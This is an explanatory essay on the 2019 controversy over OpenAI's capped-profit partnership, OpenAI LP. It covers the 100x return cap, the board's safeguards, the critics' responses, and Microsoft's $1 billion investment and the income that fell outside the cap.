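# The 2019 controversy over OpenAI LP and its 100x profit cap

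## How OpenAI LP was set up and what the 100x cap limited

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company because it could take money from investors and pay them back only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. The multiple was 100 for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, which kept control. Critics objected on the day of the announcement, and lawyers were still arguing about the change in court in 2026.

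Much of the criticism goes back to a phrase in the founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015), which promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's backers, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the first few years. Far less than $1 billion ever came in. The yearly tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of about $130.5 million from 2016 through 2019. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and all other donors together gave more than $90 million.

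### Why OpenAI left the pure nonprofit form

The first reason was the cost of computing. OpenAI (2024) dates its change of mind to early 2017, when its researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and found that they needed far more computing power than planned. That June, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that engineers had learned to run one experiment across hundreds of processors, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger. A month later, Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated the cost at $12 million for equipment plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year.

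Donors could have covered that much, since they gave $49.9 million in 2018. But Sutskever projected that hardware spending would rise exponentially every year from there, which donors could hardly cover. He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work people do, might take up to $10 billion in hardware, while OpenAI's entire spending in 2017 was $28.7 million.

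OpenAI also had to compete on pay with Google and Facebook for a small number of researchers. It paid some of them very well for a charity (Sutskever received $1.9 million in 2016), but a charity has no shares to give its staff. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), from opponents of a later restructuring, quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation as ruling out "the private gain of any person". In January 2018, fourteen months before OpenAI announced the new company, chief technology officer Greg Brockman told Musk, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." In the same email, he reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had approached. He also wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because the moral high ground was its biggest tool, so the leadership already knew it would be giving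 up that advantage.

Musk's exit made the funding problem worse. In 2015 he had told his co-founders that he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide" of the $1 billion. By the summer of 2017 he and they agreed that OpenAI needed some kind of for-profit company, but that autumn they could not agree on who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman answered that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the talks, later proposed folding OpenAI into his car company Tesla, and left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

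OpenAI selected and published these emails while Musk was suing it, so the selection presumably favors OpenAI. Still, the messages are dated and come from both parties, and they leave little doubt that the nonprofit structure was in question by mid-2017.

In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI wrote that it had needed to pay competitively "to survive". Altman sounded calmer in December 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He may have been counting money not yet in the bank, since the nonprofit ended 2018 with net assets of only $2.2 million. But his email suggests he wanted to keep pace with Google, and "survive" seems a strong word for that.

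### The partnership and its rules

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a structure in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial stake without running it. In its announcement of March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) named the nonprofit as general partner and investors and employees as limited partners. According to the tax filing for 2020, reproduced on the website Siviq, the nonprofit instead controlled the partnership "through control of its general partner", which implies a separate legal entity between them. The nonprofit's board had final authority under either arrangement.

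The nonprofit put some of its assets into the partnership. In return, according to the 2025 letter, it received a capped stake, set at the assets' fair market value by an independent valuation. It also had the right to whatever was left once everyone else had reached their caps. About 100 people worked for OpenAI LP at launch. The nonprofit kept its educational programs and some policy work, and its yearly expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

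OpenAI then placed several restraints on the new company. The broadest was a legal duty to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles OpenAI had published in 2018. This was the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation", and every investor and employee signed an agreement that it came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". For example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a race in which safety suffered, even if its investors then got nothing.

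The paperwork for investors and employees opened with a warning in a large purple box. OpenAI quoted from the warning in its 2025 letter, and nearly the same words appear at the top of a later investor agreement, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). According to the warning, the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The company "may never make a profit" and may put all of its cash flow back into research without owing investors anything.

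Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. These expressly included any decision to pay investors and employees.

These restraints are real but have gaps. OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict, and the rules covered only stakes in the partnership. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber later objected that the director Adam D'Angelo was running a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it. The 2019 rules, as published, would not have covered that conflict. OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", so it never promised to keep the structure permanently.

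### Who sat on the board in March 2019

The announcement on OpenAI's website today almost certainly gives the wrong list of directors for March 11, 2019, the date in its footnote. It names Brockman, Sutskever and Altman as the employees on the board, and D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis as the outsiders. But the technology news site TechCrunch published the same list that day with Sue Yoon in place of Zilis. Loeber found in archived web pages that OpenAI's own homepage of March 11 also listed Yoon.

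OpenAI's tax filings strongly indicate that the eighth director at the launch was Yoon, not Zilis. They list Yoon as a director for 2018 and 2019, and Zilis only from 2020. The filings seem to include anyone who served at some point in the year, since the one for 2021 lists both Karnofsky, who left that autumn, and Helen Toner, who joined in September. If Zilis had been on the board in March 2019, the 2019 filing should therefore list her, but it doesn't. Fortune (2026), covering Zilis's testimony at the trial between Musk and OpenAI, also reported that she served on the board from 2020 to 2023. The discrepancy most likely arose because someone at OpenAI edited the page later.

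The mix-up matters a little because Zilis had carried messages between Musk and OpenAI during the 2017 talks. A reader of the live page could conclude that Musk had a close associate on the board when OpenAI launched the for-profit company.

The minority rule allowed at most three of the eight directors to hold stakes. Hoffman was a borderline case because his charitable foundation was one of the first investors, and OpenAI did not say whether a foundation's stake counted as the director's own.

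### What the cap was

OpenAI agreed a cap on returns in advance with each limited partner in OpenAI LP, and the cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI justified that multiple as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and said it expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. TechCrunch reported that later rounds would get a smaller multiple, although OpenAI had only said it expected this. Employees' returns were also capped, but OpenAI published no figure for that cap.

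OpenAI named two of the first investors, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation, but not the others. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not in the first round, Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI did not publish the amounts, but Vinod Khosla later said at an event covered by Fortune (2023) that his firm wrote a $50 million check in 2019. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, adds that the money bought 5% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla told her that the investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and that he sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" it looked. He told this story after the bet had paid off and may have embellished it. But the letter, if it read as he remembers, supports OpenAI's claim that early investors saw a large risk.

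At 100x, Khosla's $50 million could earn at most $5 billion. An ordinary shareholder who bought in at a $1 billion valuation would earn a 100x return only when the company was worth $100 billion, or more if new shares had diluted the stake. Below that level, a 100x cap would not reduce the investor's return.

OpenAI's published terms also set no time limit on the cap. An investor who reached 100x after ten years would have earned about 58% a year, and one who reached it after twenty years about 26%.

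### What the nonprofit would receive

In the simplest case, investors collect everything until they reach their caps and the nonprofit collects everything afterwards. Write P for the total that the company ever pays out, I for the sum each investor put in, and c for that investor's cap as a multiple. Then:

Nonprofit's share = P − (I₁ × c₁ + I₂ × c₂ + …), or zero if that is negative.

If a hypothetical investor put in $100 million at a 100x cap, the first $10 billion of payouts would go to that investor before the nonprofit received anything. A second investor who put in $500 million at a 20x cap would add another $10 billion ahead of the nonprofit, because the cap would be a fifth as high but apply to five times as much money.

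| Total payouts (invented figures) | Nonprofit's share, first investor only | Nonprofit's share, both investors |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $15 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | $80 billion |
| $1 trillion | $990 billion | $980 billion |

A falling multiple therefore did not guarantee that the nonprofit would start receiving money sooner, because the timing also depended on how much OpenAI raised. The table shows what OpenAI was counting on when it wrote that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Nearly all of the money would go to the nonprofit if payouts reached the hundreds of billions, but investors could take all of it if OpenAI became a very successful company on a smaller scale.

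Employees and the nonprofit also held capped stakes, so the nonprofit might have collected something before the outside investors reached their limits. In March 2019, OpenAI did not publish the order of payment.

### What the cap left alone

P in the formula is the money paid out to holders of stakes, not revenue or profit. If OpenAI LP had earned $50 billion in a year, spent all of it on data centers and paid out nothing, no investor would have been any closer to the cap. The cap also did not limit how large the company could grow.

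The cap also did not cover salaries, which a company pays as an expense before it distributes profits. For employees, it applied only to what they earned on their stakes. OpenAI reported that Sutskever received $29,167 from the nonprofit and $234,274 from related organizations for 2019, none of which counted toward the cap.

The cap did not restrict commercial contracts either. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after building safe AGI. But it presented these as current plans, introduced with the words "Today, we believe", and the cap did not require OpenAI to keep to them. In 2020 it began letting selected developers build its language model GPT-3 into their own apps. An investor that also sold OpenAI computing time, as Microsoft did, could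 earn money on those sales without using up any of its cap.

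## The reaction in March 2019

Critics of OpenAI LP had two main complaints. They thought that a cap of 100 times the investment was too high to limit anything, and they doubted that OpenAI could keep putting its mission first once it had to attract investors.

The argument was heated but not especially large. The announcement got 269 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had got 426 a month earlier, and Microsoft's investment got 1,119 that July. Points count upvotes, not objections, so they measure interest only roughly. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote down his view on March 12 but did not publish it until 2020, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He had not wanted to get involved while "lots of people were yelling".

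### Whether 100x limited anything

TechCrunch explained that an investor who put in $10 million would not reach the cap until the investment had returned $1 billion. It said it understood why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. Vice sarcastically called the caps "extremely modest" and wrote that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists. The newsletter Tech Brew (2019) wrote "Bummer" about the first investors being limited to 100 times their money.

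None of the three worked out what the multiple meant for an investor, which depends on how long the money is tied up and how likely it is to be lost. An investor who reaches a cap of c times the investment after n years has earned an annual return of c^(1/n) − 1. A 100x cap therefore allows 58% a year over ten years or 26% over twenty, and few investors would consider either return too low.

But those are the returns if OpenAI succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with probability p and failure pays nothing. Under a cap of c times the original stake, an investor can expect at most p × c times that stake on average. With a 1% chance of success, an investor under a 100x cap at best breaks even, while a 10x cap would require at least a 10% chance.

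| Cap | Yearly return if reached in 10 years | Yearly return if reached in 20 years | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| 20x | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| 100x | 58% | 26% | 1% |

Breaking even after ten years is a poor result, so an investor would need better odds than these. An average return of 10% a year means expecting about 2.6 times the original stake after ten years. That requires a 2.6% chance of success under a 100x cap, 13% under a 20x cap and 26% under a 10x cap. Over twenty years, the required chances rise to about 7%, 34% and 67%.

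An investor who gave OpenAI a 3% chance of success within ten years could therefore reasonably accept a 100x cap and turn down a 20x cap. Investors who gave it a 50% chance would expect up to 50 times their money back under the 100x cap, and the critics would be right to call that absurdly generous. OpenAI's claim that the multiple matched the risks is defensible if the chance of success was a few percent, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate.

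This defense is weak because it assumes that investors get nothing if OpenAI fails to build AGI. OpenAI might have missed AGI and still become a good software company. Suppose, with invented odds, that it had a 1% chance of AGI, in which case investors would reach their cap, and a 10% chance of a more ordinary success that could pay them 20 times their money. The expected return would be 3 times the investment under a 100x cap, 2.2 times under a 20x cap and 1.1 times under a 10x cap. Only the 100x cap would satisfy the investor who wants 10% a year for ten years. But if the chance of ordinary success were 15%, the 20x cap would return 3.2 times the investment, which would also satisfy that investor. TechCrunch's suggestion of 20x is therefore hard to dismiss if OpenAI had a fair chance of making money without AGI.

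In March 2019, OpenAI said it hoped to leave the question of returns until it had built safe AGI. Vice complained that it was unclear how OpenAI's technologies would ever produce the value to pay investors. That complaint helps the case for a high cap, because a company without a business plan is a riskier investment. The case weakened in 2020, when OpenAI started giving developers access to GPT-3.

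OpenAI answered the charge of greed by saying that, if it succeeded, it would create vastly more value than it would owe investors and employees. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post that Brockman and Sutskever published on the day of the announcement, helps explain why they thought so. It defined AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The world economy produced more than $80 trillion a year at the time. A company that collected even 1% of that would take in over $800 billion a year, while a hypothetical $100 million investment capped at 100x could return at most $10 billion in total.

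At that scale the choice of multiple hardly matters to the nonprofit. If OpenAI LP had raised only that $100 million and paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $990 billion under a 100x cap and $998 billion under a 20x cap, leaving aside what employees were owed. If it paid out $10 billion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under a 100x cap and $8 billion under a 20x cap. The difference is never more than $8 billion, but that could be most of the money if the company were only moderately successful. The critics were therefore right that a 100x cap would do little to restrain an ordinary successful startup, and OpenAI was right that the cap would send nearly everything to the nonprofit if AGI proved as lucrative as it hoped.

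TechCrunch compared the offer to "great terms on Martian real estate" and wrote that AGI was nowhere near being achieved. It conceded that if anyone could build AGI, it would most likely be a leading laboratory with a very large budget. Vice went further and reported that experts had called AGI a conceptual myth. It also complained that OpenAI LP would enrich venture capitalists, but investors in a company chasing a myth should expect to lose their money. Both complaints can be right only if OpenAI could make its investors rich from less ambitious AI, or if hype alone could raise the value of their stakes. Vice did say that hype would probably help OpenAI financially.

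### Investors and the mission

The second complaint concerned OpenAI's 2015 founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". TechCrunch thought this promise left little room for interpretation. It wrote that OpenAI would now make decisions "very much informed by that need" and asked how that differed from the giant companies with which OpenAI had contrasted itself. Vice was not surprised by the change, because so many of OpenAI's founders and backers had made their careers in venture capital, and concluded that "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity".

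Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who run charities, objected to the plan to let some directors hold a financial interest. "Maybe we should call this 'partial inurement'?" it wrote. Inurement is the term in American charity law for a charity's earnings going to insiders, such as founders or directors. The phrase was a joke, because the law bans inurement completely for charities of OpenAI's type. It was weak as a legal argument, since a charity may control a business that has outside investors if the terms are fair to the charity, and OpenAI LP was a separate entity. The magazine also wrote that OpenAI would "cease being a nonprofit", although the nonprofit survived and controlled the new company. Its concern about directors was still reasonable, because some of the people responsible for guarding the mission could stand to gain from the company.

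OpenAI replied to this point by citing its rule that directors with stakes could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. TechCrunch wrote that this "theoretically" left the keys to the safe with people who had no reason to rob it. The rule dealt with directors' personal profit, but it could do much less about the conflict the whole board faced because OpenAI expected to need far more money than it had just raised.

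OpenAI had promised at its founding to work free of the need for a financial return, but the investment terms did not remove that need. Investors had agreed that the mission came first and that they might never see a profit, so they would have had trouble demanding one, but they could still refuse to invest again. Even a director who had no stake and cared only about the mission might therefore favor a profitable product, because it would make the next round of funding easier. At a conference that October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). For comparison, Vanian noted that the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion every year.

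The founders mostly defended the change as unavoidable. In a Reddit comment on the day of the announcement, which TechCrunch quoted, Sutskever wrote that there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research" without "massively increasing our compute investment". Vice cited a Wired report that OpenAI wanted to be able to compete with corporate groups such as Google's DeepMind. Tech Brew was sarcastic about the cap but accepted this argument, writing that "philanthropy only goes so far" against big Silicon Valley companies and rising Chinese ones. An OpenAI speaker at Stanford later said, in a talk published as STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), that it is harder to persuade people to donate than to invest because donors never see their money again.

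According to the developer news site Changelog, some software developers said that OpenAI was presenting money as the only barrier to AGI, or writing as if it would develop AGI in isolation. The first criticism is a little unfair to Sutskever, who had said that more computing was necessary but not that it would be enough.

But his argument depends on OpenAI having to stay at the cutting edge. A laboratory that only studied safety or tested other companies' systems could have lived on donations for much longer. OpenAI had rejected that path in its 2018 Charter, where it argued that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone who disagreed with the Charter on this point had no reason to accept that the new company was necessary.

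Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded to another suspicion, that the leadership had sprung the change on people. He told TechCrunch that "we've been talking to everyone involved for more than a year about this". Emails that OpenAI later released make this plausible, since they show its leaders discussing a for-profit company in 2017. Irpan also noticed current and former employees tweeting about long internal discussions. Those who spoke up were cautiously supportive, but he pointed out that the sample was biased because unhappy employees had good reasons to stay quiet. Clark did not say whether "everyone involved" included the donors, who had kept giving in 2018 during those talks. The general public, whom OpenAI had promised to benefit when it was founded, heard of the plan when it was finished.

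### Distrust left over from GPT-2

OpenAI made these arguments at a bad moment. Less than four weeks earlier, on February 14, it had presented GPT-2, a program that continues any text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published only a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might misuse it, for example to produce fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the largest only in November, so outsiders still could not examine the full model in March.

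Many machine learning researchers saw this as a publicity stunt, and others objected that a laboratory called OpenAI was keeping its work closed. TechCrunch alluded to the episode in its report on OpenAI LP, describing research "occasionally withheld in order to save the world". Others took the danger more seriously, and Nonprofit Quarterly quoted a report that MIT and IBM had developed an algorithm to combat such machine-written text.

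Some people who sympathized with OpenAI still disliked how it had handled the announcement. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Any response from OpenAI or EA in general about the...*, one commenter agreed with the decision not to release GPT-2 immediately but thought that many of OpenAI's press releases read like hype. The commenter wrote that provoking such a strong negative reaction was no way to become the trusted authority on AI safety.

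The new company made the suspicion worse because it gave OpenAI another possible motive for withholding GPT-2. A nonprofit has little to gain financially from keeping a model private, so its talk of safety is fairly easy to believe, but a company with investors might be protecting something it hopes to sell. Nobody in March 2019 had evidence that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for commercial reasons, and it did eventually release the full model. But outsiders could no longer rule out that motive based on OpenAI's legal form. The distrust lasted. *OpenAI Under Fire* reported that when a magazine published a long critique of OpenAI in 2020, Musk seconded it and said he did not trust the leadership to develop safe AI.

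### What divided the two camps

Irpan's post is the most useful account of the dispute from that week, partly because he was not very invested in either side. He described reactions ranging from "yeah makes sense" to disgust, and his own was a long, reluctant "okay". He thought 100x was about what an early investor earns from a "really good startup", though less than from the most successful ones.

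The disgusted side, as he described it, felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI for being a nonprofit in a field full of companies. Most of the people who thought the change made sense saw a serious chance of AGI in the near term, meaning at least about 5%. On that view, an organization that wants any influence over how AGI arrives needs hardware and staff, and therefore investors. The cap and the controlling nonprofit then look like sensible attempts to limit the damage from taking investment.

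Irpan thought the two sides kept talking past each other because OpenAI's defenders assumed the critics had not understood the argument, and wrote blog posts explaining it again. The critics had understood it well enough, he wrote, but "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument". In his account, they saw the talk of AGI as a front for keeping the company solvent. He did not blame them much, since people who had long worked in machine learning had presumably seen plenty of companies mislead their investors, and nobody was obliged to take OpenAI at its word. He also suspected that OpenAI's staff were more sincere than the critics believed, because a laboratory founded to build AGI attracts people who expect AGI soon and puts off those who don't.

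Irpan's own forecast in March 2019 was a 10% chance of AGI by 2045, which he later moved up to 2035. The original forecast makes the 100x cap look much less generous. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of being the company that built AGI, if anyone did. Its chance of success by 2045 would then be 2%, and an investor counting on AGI alone could expect at most twice the original stake after as long as 26 years, or about 2.7% a year. Irpan was relaxed about this. If AGI did not come soon, he wrote, investors would lose money they had knowingly put at risk, and the world would get some interesting research. He regretted, though, that other speculative research might go unfunded as a result.

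Disagreement about AGI explains most of the quarrel over the size of the cap, but less of the worry about the mission. On the mission, Irpan relayed a question from critics without answering it: "How do we know the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on?" OpenAI had already changed from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, and the critics wanted to know what would stop it from moving further in that direction. They also asked whether directors with financial stakes might use their wealth to gain influence over the rest of the board. Irpan described an organization's culture as something that "bleeds organically" rather than dying overnight.

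People who expected AGI soon had more reason to worry about the size of the cap than skeptics did. If AGI never arrives, the size matters little, because investors will probably not reach even 100x. If AGI does arrive, raising the cap on a $100 million investment from 100x to 1000x moves up to $90 billion from the nonprofit to investors.

The published rules offered only partial protection. Directors with financial stakes should have had to sit out a vote to raise the cap, because it would directly pit the investors' interests against the nonprofit's. But the remaining directors could still agree to a higher cap if they believed that OpenAI could not raise money otherwise, and OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure. The cap therefore depended on the board's ability to turn investors down, and OpenAI removed it altogether in October 2025.

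People who worried about AI safety said little in public that March, though they might have been expected to lead the opposition. On one forum where many of them wrote, a link to the announcement drew no comments. A fuller discussion took place there in 2020, after the release of GPT-3, and one contributor called the creation of OpenAI LP moderately encouraging. This writer agreed that financial incentives are dangerous by default but thought the safeguards were basically adequate, having spent an hour trying and failing to improve on the structure. The writer also believed that the partnership had made OpenAI much less likely to turn into a regular for-profit company than it had been before 2019.

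The same contributor ranked the capped returns fairly low among the safeguards. The contributor ranked the nonprofit board's control first, along with the fact that investors could not choose the board's members, whereas in a normal company they would. Another participant was less reassured and replied that financial pressure might lead a laboratory to go slightly further than it should while everything still looked fine.

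## Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019

On July 22, 2019, four months after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the new partnership. That was more than seven times what donors gave OpenAI from 2016 through 2019. Microsoft became by far the largest investor, so the worry about investors' influence now applied mostly to Microsoft.

### What the companies announced

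In its press release, Microsoft (2019) said the two companies would jointly build supercomputing technology for Azure, its cloud computing service. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI technologies. OpenAI (2019) added in its own post that Microsoft would be its "exclusive cloud provider".

OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing. Building a product was the most obvious way to cover the cost, it wrote, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The plan was literally consistent with OpenAI's March statement that it was not working on commercial products, because Microsoft would do the selling. But OpenAI no longer expected to put off the question of revenue until it had built AGI.

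The words "pre-AGI" limited what Microsoft could get. Goldman (2024) explained in *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover such a system. The board could therefore deny Microsoft access to any system it judged to be AGI.

Data Center Dynamics reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, said Microsoft was investing cash rather than Azure credits, and that OpenAI would spend it within five years, "and maybe much faster". But OpenAI had just agreed to buy its computing from Microsoft, so some of the cash was likely to return to Microsoft. On the day of the deal, Fortune (2019) described Microsoft as gaining a prominent cloud customer.

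### The argument in public

*How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contained the fullest public exchange, two days later. Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were founding a nonprofit for the good of mankind was fooling themselves. He called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". He was criticizing the founders more than the deal, and he offered no evidence about their motives. He also noted that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions, which raised the question of what it was buying.

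Brockman saw no contradiction between licensing technology and OpenAI's founding philosophy. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse if doing so went against its mission. Licensing was meant to pay for building AGI.

If Brockman described the contract correctly, it contained a real safeguard. GeekWire, a technology news site that later reviewed the court filings, wrote that Microsoft got "a commercial license to OpenAI's technology". That fits his description only if OpenAI could choose what the license covered. Even then, refusing to license a technology would cost OpenAI income that it said it needed, and might annoy Microsoft, which supplied all of its computing.

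OpenAI would not tell Kahn what Microsoft's profit cap was. It repeated that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity. Outsiders could not check that claim for Microsoft's investment without knowing the cap.

### What Microsoft wanted

Much of Microsoft's side of the story became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire read more than 200 documents from the case and cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The selection presumably makes OpenAI and Microsoft look worse.

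Microsoft had been an unenthusiastic partner. In 2016 Altman negotiated what he called a "compute donation" from Microsoft, worth $50 million over three years. When OpenAI asked for far more in 2017 to train its Dota 2 program, Microsoft executive Jason Zander refused to "take a complete bath" on the deal, and OpenAI went to Google. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable supplier of chips.

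On March 7, 2018, a year before the public heard of OpenAI LP, Scott wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Scott played down the email in his testimony. According to GeekWire, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue its commercial plans, not questioning its mission. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company and joining the nonprofit's board. That may well have settled his worry. But his email referred to "donors" in the plural and to what they had meant to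 fund, so it raises a question about the mission whatever he intended.

Some donors knew about the move to a for-profit structure before Microsoft invested, and Musk, at least, had a chance to object. In a September 2017 email included in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Shivon Zilis relayed Altman's account that Holden Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman sent Musk the partnership's term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In April 2019 he asked Musk for time to talk about Microsoft's investment. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, read the term sheet and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to present as a noble cause when the investors would be so focused on their returns.

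Microsoft changed its mind because of Google. On June 12, 2019, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale". In the published email chain, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Nadella copied in the finance chief, Amy Hood, and wrote that Scott had explained "why I want us to do this". Nadella said in his deposition that Gates preferred to build the technology in-house.

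Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board that month to approve the $1 billion. Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that Microsoft would learn from it what to build, GeekWire reported. This answers Recht's question fairly well, because Microsoft had plenty of researchers but lacked the machines and experience to train very large models. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

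### Income outside the cap

None of these reasons depended on a share of OpenAI's profits, and Hood doubted that the cap on that share meant much. Eight days before the announcement, she wrote to Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more money from Azure than from any capped return on its investment.

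Hood could say this because payments for computing did not count toward the cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI spent the whole $1 billion on Azure and that the service cost Microsoft $700 million to provide. Microsoft would have earned $300 million, kept its entire stake and used up none of its cap. Because OpenAI would have recorded the bill as an expense, Microsoft would also have been paid before any profits were divided between investors and the nonprofit.

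Microsoft's income from licensing OpenAI's models for its own software did not count toward the cap either, because it came from selling software. Customers would pay Microsoft, which might pay OpenAI a fee and keep the rest.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it had to rent computing from somebody, and that Amazon or Google would have earned uncapped profits on the same work. Nobody expects a charity to cap its suppliers' profits. But Microsoft was both the main investor and the only cloud provider, so OpenAI could not easily threaten to take its business elsewhere. Microsoft could also keep earning from Azure after reaching its cap, so the cap did little to weaken its interest in OpenAI's commercial growth.

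Hood's forecast has held up on revenue, though not yet clearly on profit. Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company had taken in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership through March 2025. He put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including the data centers, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026. OpenAI has since committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services.

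### Microsoft's multiple in 2019

Microsoft's cap was probably below 100x, although no published figure confirms this. OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the 100x round. On the day of the deal, Data Center Dynamics calculated that a 100x cap, if it applied to Microsoft, would allow a return of $100 billion. The site also cited Altman's earlier defense of such a high limit, that AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach.

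Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, later said "we know it's 100 times" for Microsoft in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. She gave no source and was describing a later structure, in which Microsoft held its stake in a subsidiary called OpenAI LLC. She may have applied the first round's figure to Microsoft. OpenAI's statement from the week of the deal is better evidence.

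A figure from the trial is also evidence against a 100x cap. According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board listed a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion of investments in OpenAI. At 100x, the first $1 billion alone could have returned $100 billion. The $92 billion seems more like a contractual limit than a forecast, because the memo also showed it growing by 20% a year from 2025. GeekWire called it a projection, however, and a forecast would not be evidence about the cap.

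If $92 billion was the limit, Microsoft's caps averaged about 7 times its investment. OpenAI had said it expected multiples to fall in later rounds, so the 2019 multiple was probably above that average. It could not have exceeded 80, assuming Microsoft could at least earn back the other $12 billion. Hood's comparison with public companies doesn't narrow this range much, because most listed companies are worth far less than even $20 billion.

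### The approval right

In March 2019 OpenAI told the public that the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June, described by GeekWire, Microsoft's investment came with a right to approve "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and any merger or dissolution. Neither company mentioned this right in its July announcement.

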